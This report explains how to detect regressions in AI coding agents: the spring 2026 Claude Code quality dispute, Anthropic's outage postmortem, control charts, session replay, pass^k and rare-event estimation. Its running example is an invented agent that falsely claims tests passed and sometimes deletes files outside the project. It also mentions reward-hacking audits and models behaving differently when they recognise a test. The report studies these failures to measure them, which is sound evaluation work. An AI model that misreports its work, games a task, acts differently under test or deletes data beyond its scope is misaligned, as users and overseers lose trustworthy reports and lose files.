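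Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the setting only hid the thinking from the display and did not change how much the model thought. He named two other changes that could have reduced the amount of thinking. Opus 4.6 launched on February 9 with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it thinks. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), the default effort level dropped to medium.

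The audit's own estimates support Cherny on the first point. Each thinking block carries a signature, a string that stays in the log after the text is removed, and its length had closely tracked the length of the text in 7,146 blocks that had both. From the signatures, benvanik estimated the typical amount of thinking:

| Period | Estimated median thinking, in characters |
|---|---|
| January 30 – February 8 | 2,200 |
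| Late February | 720 |
| March 1 – 5 | 560 |
| From March 12 | 600 |

If the estimates are right, nearly all of the fall came before Claude Code began hiding the text and none came after it hid everything, so hiding the text can't explain the fall. Something else may have reduced the thinking.

Cherny's two causes are also in doubt for this user. The report's author, posting as noxa in the same discussion, said he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, reports that Laurenzo likewise replied that maximum effort had not helped. The figures didn't drop after the default changed in March, which fits their account, since a new default doesn't affect someone who has chosen another setting. Adaptive thinking could still explain the February drop if he turned it off only later. The audit doesn't give the dates when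 he changed either setting, so nobody can check these explanations against the weekly figures.

### Comparing the decline with three product changes

On April 23, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to the lower default effort, the bug that kept clearing old reasoning, and the instruction to keep replies short. Here are the starting dates of these three changes beside the audit's weekly figures. The first and last weeks are incomplete because the logs begin on a Friday and end on a Wednesday.

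| Week beginning | File reads per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default (February 9) |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered (March 4) |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Reasoning bug introduced (March 26) |
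| March 30 | 1.6 | |

If we exclude the incomplete first week, reads per edit halved from 6.3 to 3.2 before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so those changes can't explain that drop. It coincided with the arrival of both Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking, so if benvanik switched models that month, he may have been comparing two models. Reads per edit halved again by the end of March. The reasoning bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to keep replies short came on April 16, two weeks after the logs end.

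InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in the audit, but says the symptoms closely match the three causes. The dates match those causes much less closely.

Anthropic confirmed several complaints by other users. People who said in March that Claude Code seemed less intelligent were using it at a lower effort level. Those who found it forgetful and repetitive after March 26 had probably encountered the reasoning bug. Anthropic believes this bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Complaints about coding quality after April 16 matched a measurable drop on one evaluation. The company had begun investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the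 company's response.

### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Choosing the lower effort level was a misjudgement that tests couldn't have prevented. Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks, and the company accepted the tradeoff. It reversed the decision on April 7, after users said they preferred the higher setting.

The reasoning bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, a condition that tests can easily leave out. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other, a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions. They took more than a week to find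 and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

An average over all sessions can also hide a fault like this. Suppose 5% of the invented agent's sessions go idle for an hour, and a bug raises the rate of false claims about tests in those sessions from 0.8% to 8%. The overall rate rises only from 0.8% to 1.16%. A separate rate for idle sessions would make the bug much easier to see.

Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction to keep replies short. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. It has since promised to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, release risky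 changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version.

Some projects have no such evaluations. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive versions of Qwen Code CLI, another coding agent. Its developers had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how many representative coding tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used. A version that solved fewer tasks or used more tokens could therefore pass every test and reach users.

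### Comparing two months of logs

The company with the invented agent can avoid most of the audit's problems if it settles the method before looking for a difference. It should freeze the detector, including any search phrases and the instructions for an LLM judge, and run the same version over all of May and June. People should then check a random sample of the detector's labels from each month, in case its error rates have changed.

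The logs may contain duplicate events that need to be removed first. *Between the Commits* reports that Claude Code often writes earlier events into the log again when it compacts a session, so a simple count includes some of them twice. Each event has a unique identifier, which a program can use to remove the copies. If sessions grow longer in June and undergo more compaction, uncorrected counts will rise even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

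Next, the company divides failures by exposure and compares like with like. Suppose it finds the following:

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | 200 failures in 4,000 (5%) | 600 failures in 12,000 (5%) |
| Other sessions | 120 failures in 36,000 (0.33%) | 160 failures in 48,000 (0.33%) |
| All sessions | 320 failures in 40,000 (0.8%) | 760 failures in 60,000 (1.27%) |

Failures more than doubled, and the overall failure rate rose by 58%. But neither type of session became less reliable. Long sessions simply grew from 10% of traffic to 20%. To hold the mix fixed, the company applies May's shares to June's rates:

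0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.33% = 0.8%.

This calculation can also hide a real fault. If a June update caused the increase in long sessions by making the agent wander, the update did increase failures, but adjusting for session length removes its effect. It is safer to group sessions by something the agent can't influence, such as the project, the programming language or the type of task the user requested.

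A comparison series helps account for influences that the company hasn't thought of. Suppose the company gives the June update to a random half of its users. The failure rate then rises from 0.8% to 1.0% among users who keep the old version, perhaps because their work is harder at the end of a quarter, and from 0.8% to 1.7% among users with the update. The estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two increases, or 0.7 percentage points. If users had chosen whether to update, the two groups might have had different kinds of work, and their failure rates might have diverged even if the update had no effect.

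Each log should also record the model, the software version, the effort level and any other settings, since the dispute over adaptive thinking could not be settled without them. Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes to Claude Code, which an auditor can compare with a weekly series, but outside users can't rely on such lists to be complete. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests for a single token to 189 commercial model services for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities behind each token, which cost little to collect and are sensitive to small changes in the model. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Their method can detect that a model has changed, but it doesn't show whether the new version is worse.

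### Choosing the date of the change

Comparing the periods before and after a date will often show a difference even if nothing happened on that date. The audit's reads per edit were lower after March 8 than before, but they would have been lower even if the whole decline had happened in mid-February. The comparison is most useful when the date comes from outside the data, such as the day of a release.

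False alarms become more likely when an analyst uses the data to pick the date of the change. Suppose a company has 60 days of failure rates with no real change. The analyst tries every split that leaves at least ten days on each side, then tests the one with the largest difference at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm is roughly one in three, because the analyst has in effect run many tests and kept the one with the largest difference. Using a threshold of about three standard errors instead of 1.96 brings the chance back to around 5%.

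A permutation test serves the same purpose without a special threshold. The analyst shuffles the 60 daily rates thousands of times, finds the largest difference over all splits in each shuffled series, and counts how often that difference exceeds the largest one in the real series. If neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, the analyst should shuffle whole weeks instead of single days. The analyst can also find the date of the change in one set of users' logs and test it in the logs of another set. The audit's division into good, transitional and degraded periods had no such check. Its weekly series, which shows that the fall began in February, is therefore more informative than its comparison of periods.

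### Control charts and fixed daily tests

The company has less need to look back through logs if it runs the same coding tasks every night and watches for a change in the failure rate. Suppose it chooses 200 tasks on which the AI makes false claims about tests fairly often, and runs each task once a night. During a month with no known problems, 4% of runs contain a false claim, or about eight a night.

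A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the nightly count against a limit that ordinary variation rarely reaches. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

200 × 0.04 + 3 × √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 16.3.

A night with 17 or more false claims therefore raises an alarm. If the failure rate stays at 4%, this happens about once every 11 months. If the rate doubles to 8%, the alarm comes after two or three nights on average, but if it rises only to 6%, it takes about ten.

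The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that all tasks are equally likely to fail. With a fixed set of tasks of mixed difficulty, the count varies somewhat less than the formula predicts, while changes in server conditions can make it vary more. The company can estimate the standard deviation directly from the month of normal nights. It should keep that month as its baseline, because if it recalculates the average from recent nights, a slow rise in the failure rate will raise the limit too.

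A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes faster because it remembers earlier nights. To watch for a rise from eight false claims to 12, the company subtracts 10, the midpoint, from each night's count and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. Here the alarm sounds when the total reaches 10:

| Night | False claims | Running total |
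|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | 13 | 10 |

No single night comes close to the limit of 17, but the total triggers an alarm on the seventh night. On average, this rule detects a rise to 6% in about half the time the control chart takes, with a similar rate of false alarms. A lower threshold would detect the rise even sooner but produce more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) presents this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring a model after release. It also warns that results may depend on earlier ones, in which case thresholds that assume independent nights can be wrong.

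After an alarm, the company can compare the old and new versions on the same tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which ignores tasks where both versions got the same result. Suppose 40 tasks changed, 27 from success to failure and 13 from failure to success. If neither version were better, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and there would be about a 2% chance of 27 or more being for the worse. The number of changed tasks alone would be weak evidence of a decline, since ordinary randomness also flips results in both directions. On large benchmarks, the test detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3%.

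### Independent trackers

Several websites run fixed tests on commercial models so that users don't have to rely on impressions. AI Stupid Level gives each model it tracks seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and longer reasoning and tool-use tests once a day. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a separate Page-Hinkley detector, a relative of the cumulative sum, for the daily results of each of these three suites. The site also runs two short probes every hour to catch a sudden collapse. As of November 13, 2026, the detectors had found no sustained decline in Opus 5.

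The tracker had followed that model since July 25, but its detectors had only 50 to 52 days of history on the current tests. When the tests change, the old baseline no longer applies, and a detector needs ten days of new results before it can raise an alarm. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026), the site never blends the three suites into one detector. This stops a gain in one suite from hiding a loss in another, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of the 26 models on the site's board has three detectors, the site runs 78. If each detector raises a false alarm every 11 months, as in the control chart above, the site would have one about every four days.

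AI Stupid Level tests models through the provider's public API, the interface that other software uses, rather than through Claude Code. Anthropic says its three faults in spring 2026 did not affect the API, so such a tracker would not have detected them.

MarginLab runs its tests in Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it gives the agent 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, and combines the results by week and month. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it always uses the latest release. MarginLab's results should therefore reflect what users receive, but a drop could come from the model or from the software around it.

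*The Claude Code Nerf* points out that MarginLab's tracker still showed a normal status when Laurenzo's complaint appeared. The commentary attributes this to an agent's ability to recover from small mistakes and still finish a benchmark task, while users notice every mistake. The sample may also have been too small. If the agent solves about half of the tasks, the measured success rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±14 percentage points for 50 runs and about ±5 for a week of 350 runs. A lasting drop of three points would take roughly six weeks to detect reliably, even with a perfectly known baseline. The instruction to keep replies short was in place for only four days. The reasoning bug lasted 15 days, but a benchmark task that runs from start to finish without an hour's pause would never trigger it.

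## Turning a report into a repeatable test

A daily test detects a fault only if it recreates the conditions that cause the fault, and a real failed session is a good guide to those conditions. Suppose one of the 12 users who complained about the coding agent lets the company use the log of a failed session. The session was long enough to trigger compaction. After compaction, the agent started the tests, the command timed out, and the agent wrote that all tests passed.

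### Saving the session

The company should save everything that could have influenced the agent's next step. This includes the model version and settings, which every log should record anyway, as well as the full transcript with tool outputs and system prompt, the tool definitions and the project's files. The company should also record which server handled each request, which an outside user can't see.

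In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) show how a missing detail can keep a replay from matching the original run. They tried to reproduce 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

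Much of that gap looks harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that didn't match at first, the replay stopped because the text about when a login expired had changed. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, the gap shrank from 26 runs to four. But a live model would read the changed text and might act on it.

A replay can pass every check and still differ from the original. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run twice, and the two reconstructions agreed on every check. Both then printed the same response to the same password-reset request but stored different data, because their random-number generators were in different states.

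### Replaying from just before the failure

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, describe a procedure for coding agents. They start a fresh copy of the software environment, rerun the recorded commands in order, and compare each result and the changed files with the record. If anything other than details such as timestamps differs, they discard the run. Otherwise they give the model the conversation up to a chosen point and let it continue with a new random seed.

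They reconstructed 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The others printed values that changed each time, so this method tends to exclude failures that depend on such variation. A timeout is a likely example, since the same command may finish in time on a less busy machine. The company can avoid the problem by saving the environment just after the timeout instead of rerunning the command.

If the company replays the session 50 times from that point and the agent makes a false claim in six of them, the estimated elicitation probability is 12%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 6% to 24%.

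The cause may lie further back, and a person or model reading the transcript often can't tell where. Shen and colleagues estimated the chance of success from many points in 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They also asked four language models to identify the first mistake. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps the models picked, and only seven of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Some real drops probably went unnoticed, because many comparisons used only 16 continuations on each side. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 40%, such a comparison would show no drop about a third of the time. Even so, the company would do better to replay from several points than to rely on one reader's guess.

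### Changing one condition at a time

Once the company can reproduce the failure, it can look for the conditions that matter. *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay* apply this idea to individual steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes a step of a failed run and re-executes everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model choose the step again and measures how the outcomes shift. The company could vary the circumstances of the session in the same way:

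| Version of the replay | False claims in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original situation | 12 |
| Full conversation instead of the compacted summary | 2 |
| Test command finishes in time | 0 |
| No instruction to keep the closing summary short | 11 |

Compaction and the timeout both seem to contribute, while the instruction about length makes little or no difference. The company needs about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 12% to 2%. To detect a fall from 12% to 6%, it would need about 350 of each. With 50 runs of each, a change from six failures to three would be very weak evidence that the failure rate had fallen.

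The company can then remove whatever doesn't matter, such as unrelated files and early messages, until it has a short test that still fails, called a minimal reproduction. This test takes less compute to run and makes the cause easier to see. Several small removals can each look harmless but together lower the failure rate, so the company should compare the final version's failure rate with the original's.

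### Writing similar scenarios

A fix could work only for this one session, so the company also needs similar scenarios, which could vary the project, the programming language and the reason the tests did not finish. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set of tasks can detect.

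The scenarios should also vary the wording of the user's request. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found that many models were sensitive to the wording, although most handled simulated tool failures well.

Some scenarios should have tests that run and pass, so that reporting success is correct. Without them, a version of the agent that never mentions test results would get a perfect score. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that an agent can pass it. If a capable model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

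### From one situation to all sessions

The 12% applies to one session from one point onwards, and most sessions never reach such a point. As in a stratified sample, the company estimates the overall failure rate by weighting each kind of situation by its share of sessions:

failure rate = sum of (share of sessions in a situation × average elicitation probability in that situation).

The company shouldn't use the 12% as the average for its kind of situation, because it chose that session after a failure. Sessions that fail tend to have higher elicitation probabilities than similar sessions that don't. Suppose it instead replays a random sample of sessions from each situation:

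| Situation | Share of sessions | Average elicitation probability | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests time out after compaction | 5% | 10% | 0.50 points |
| Tests time out, no compaction | 9% | 2% | 0.18 points |
| Tests finish normally | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0.12 points |
| No tests to run | 62.5% | 0% | 0 |
| All sessions | 100% | | 0.80% |

The shares of sessions have to come from real logs, and errors in them matter as much as errors in the replays. If timeouts after compaction occurred in 10% of sessions instead of 5%, with normal test runs reduced to match, the total failure rate would be about 1.3%.

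### Checking the test on good and bad versions

Before relying on the test, the company should check that it fails on a version of the agent with the fault and passes on one without it. Suppose the faulty version makes a false claim in 12% of runs and the sound version in 0.5%. If the test has 50 runs and a single false claim fails it, the sound version fails 22% of the time. If failing takes at least three false claims, the sound version fails only 0.2% of the time, but the faulty version passes about 5% of the time. These figures assume that every run of a given version is equally likely to produce a false claim. If the false claims are concentrated in a few scenarios, the company should run the whole test several times on each version to see how much the count varies.

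The test also needs independent evidence that the "sound" version does not have the fault, such as an audit of random logs. If both versions pass, the test may be too weak to detect the fault, or both versions may have the fault.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August and September 2025, Anthropic served faulty versions of Claude that its tests could not distinguish from working ones. Users began reporting worse replies in early August, but the company couldn't at first tell these reports apart from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults, which it described in a postmortem that September.

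| Fault | Models | Began | Main fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 and 12 |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others had none. On Amazon's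 cloud service the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

Replaying a user's prompt would often have missed this fault. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 50 independent replays have only a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Even then, the misrouted request may still get a good reply. Average scores would also have barely moved in early August. If misrouting cut the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 40%, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.3 percentage points then and by 6.4 in the worst hour.

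The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler fault had a longer history. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chips, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, parts of the calculation could differ on which token was most probable, and the software sometimes excluded that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, unaware that it had also been masking a fault in the approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens.

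This fault was especially hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually produced a minimal reproduction for the compiler's developers, a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

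Anthropic normally checked new releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trials on small groups of users. It says these evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

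The company corrected the routing, added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, and replaced the approximate routine with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. These measures did not prevent the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which came from changes to the product around the model.

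### Many scenarios or many repeats

With a budget of 1,000 runs, the company could run 1,000 scenarios once each or 20 scenarios 50 times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the estimated average for *M* scenarios with *N* runs each:

variance = (*B* + *W*/*N*) / *M*.

*B* is the variance of the elicitation probability across scenarios. *W* is the average across scenarios of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of a scenario with elicitation probability *p*. More repeats reduce only the part of the estimate's variance that comes from *W*, while more scenarios reduce both parts.

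Suppose half of the possible scenarios have an elicitation probability of 20% and the others never fail. The average is 10%, *B* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.08.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.6 |

If scenarios cost nothing to write, the best way to estimate an average failure rate is to run each one once. If writing a scenario costs as much as *c* runs, the most economical number of runs per scenario is √(*c* × *W*/*B*), where *W* is the variance between runs of the same scenario and *B* is the variance between scenarios' failure rates. For example, if *c* is 50 and *W*/*B* is 8, the best number is 20 runs per scenario.

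All of this assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter. Milletarì and Kundu point out that running more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Succeeding every time

Measuring consistency requires repeated attempts. A common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark. A more lenient measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task, pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%, while pass@3 is 98%.

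An agent's average success rate on a benchmark isn't enough to calculate its pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the others has a pass^5 of 80%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 33%. The evaluator therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. For the coding agent, pass^20 is 85% in the thin version described earlier and 99% in the concentrated one.

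If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the obvious estimate of pass^k is (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, but on average it is too high. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

[*c*! / (*c* − *k*)!] / [*n*! / (*n* − *k*)!], or zero if *c* is less than *k*.

With eight successes in ten runs, this gives 47% for pass^3, compared with 51% from the simpler formula.

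The difference can be large in published results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. With the simpler formula, it reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2. But the model succeeded all 20 times on only 44 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 8.7%.

The estimates are probably somewhat high, but they still show a wide gap between occasional and dependable success. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success (58.31%) but second in pass^20 (46.89%), so it was unusually consistent on the tasks it could do.

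Other benchmarks show the same gap with fewer repeats. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores were two to three times as high when an agent had to succeed at least once in three attempts as when it had to succeed all three times. Sediqin and colleagues found that of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, only 12 passed every time.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, so the same models might give different results with a different program.

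### Generating scenarios automatically

Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand takes a long time, so some researchers use language models to write them. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model invents a situation from a short instruction, then plays the user and simulates the tools. The target model responds over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) says that Petri 2.0 came with 181 instructions for the auditor. The auditor can normally roll the conversation back and try another approach, which helps it discover unexpected behaviour.

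Bloom is a related tool for measuring a behaviour that researchers have already identified. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bloom*, it works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. A model writes scenarios intended to bring the behaviour out.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the target, simulating the user and the tools.
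4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7, which Gupta and colleagues call the elicitation rate. This rate is an average over invented scenarios, unlike the elicitation probability, which applies to a single prompt.

To validate the tool, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every behaviour except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong tendencies, but an instructed behaviour may be much more obvious than a naturally occurring fault. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

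Bloom normally generates new scenarios each time, which makes it harder to compare versions of an agent. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) avoided this by reusing the same 36 scenarios for every model, which were the valid ones out of 40 requested. Newer tools cover other settings. *Fig* (2026), for example, generates multi-agent strategic games with rules that let a program check some behaviour directly.

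The coding agent's company could give Bloom a description of the agent's false claims about tests and quickly get scenarios. A judge could compare each claim with the test runs in the transcript, as the company's definition requires. But Bloom simulates the tools, so its invented timeouts might not affect the agent the way real ones do. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom to judge whether code works.

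### Why a provoked rate is not a rate in use

Suppose Petri or Bloom gets a model to make a false claim about tests in 40% of scenarios. The rate in users' sessions may be lower, because the tool selects situations likely to cause the failure. If 1% of real sessions resembled those scenarios, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If one in 10,000 did, they would add 0.004 points. This calculation requires scenarios that have a clear counterpart in real use.

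Searching for a failure can also raise its measured rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing a false claim, an auditor that can roll back and try ten times will get one about 40% of the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* disabled rollback to simplify its measurements. Bloom doesn't use rollback, but its simulated user can keep pressing until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.

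The result also depends heavily on the auditor's instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here means completing an impossible task by an unintended workaround. With one pair of auditor and target models, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. A summary of the benchmark without the transcripts produced most of that increase, probably because the auditor could learn from it what kind of situation to create. With another pair, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor received a real codebase for inspiration. The target model stayed the same in each comparison. Each average came from about 20 audits, but random variation is unlikely to explain such large differences.

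A model may also behave differently if it recognises the scenario as a test.

Provoked failures are still useful for comparing versions, because a change in the rate of a frequent failure takes far fewer runs to detect. In scenarios that provoke the failure 40% of the time, the company would need about 80 independent runs per version to detect that the rate had halved, compared with 5,850 random sessions. The company would have to keep the scenarios, auditor and judge fixed, and the failure rate in real use might still fall by much more or much less than half.

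## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they almost never happen. If the invented coding agent deletes files outside the user's project in one request in 100,000, it will do so about 12 times in a month of 1,200,000 requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, even a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

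Running the agent and counting the deletions would be very expensive. To estimate a small rate *p* with a standard error of *ε*, a tester needs about

*n* = *p* / *ε*²

runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, whose title refers to a success rate of 99.999%, Kim, Gu and colleagues apply this formula to a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A standard error of a tenth of that rate requires 0.00001 / 0.000001², or 10 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At ten cents a run, the test would cost $1 million.

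A much smaller test of 10,000 runs would have a 90% chance of finding no deletions, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03%, 30 times the true rate. Methods that need fewer runs either concentrate them where failures are likely and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from failures common enough to measure.

### Giving risky requests more test runs

Suppose the company's engineers suspect that the deletions happen when users ask the agent to clear temporary files from a shared drive. These clean-up requests make up 1 in 10,000 requests in the logs. The engineers run 1,000 clean-up requests and 1,000 other requests chosen at random. The agent deletes files outside the project in 100 of the clean-up runs and in none of the others.

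The raw failure rate in this test is 5%, because clean-up requests make up half of the runs. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight, which serves the same purpose as the weights in a stratified sample of sessions:

weight = share of real requests / share of test runs.

The weight is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, for a clean-up request and 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2, for any other request. Adding the weights of the failing runs and dividing by the number of runs gives

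(100 × 0.0002 + 0 × 2) / 2,000 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 10%, because the estimate rests on 100 failures. The engineers have matched the precision of 10 million ordinary runs with 2,000. As with the replayed sessions, though, the result is only as accurate as the shares of real traffic behind it.

This method usually misses failures in kinds of request that nobody thought to include. Suppose requests to rename linked folders are just as common as clean-up requests and also lead to a deletion 10% of the time. The true failure rate is then 2 in 100,000. The 1,000 random other requests have about a 10% chance of including even one renaming request, and only about a 1% chance of including a deletion caused by one. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with the same small standard error. In the remaining 1%,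 a single deletion with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which makes the estimate correct on average over many such tests.

The 1,000 sound runs on other requests do little to rule this out, because their upper bound of 0.3% is 300 times the estimate.

### Searching for prompts that fail

Engineers can use a program to search for risky prompts instead of relying on their own suspicions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave an early formal statement of the problem of estimating very rare behaviours. If a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, its observed rate in n random samples will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They studied a simple case in which prompts are drawn at random, the model always picks its most probable token, and the task is to estimate how often it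 picks one particular token.

Some methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare token search for prompts that produce it and then reweight them. Another method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output. It splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, which turns *n* real activations into *n*² artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined both approaches on small models, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable prompt and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and it tended to overestimate rare events.

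Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when they penalised both errors about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates.

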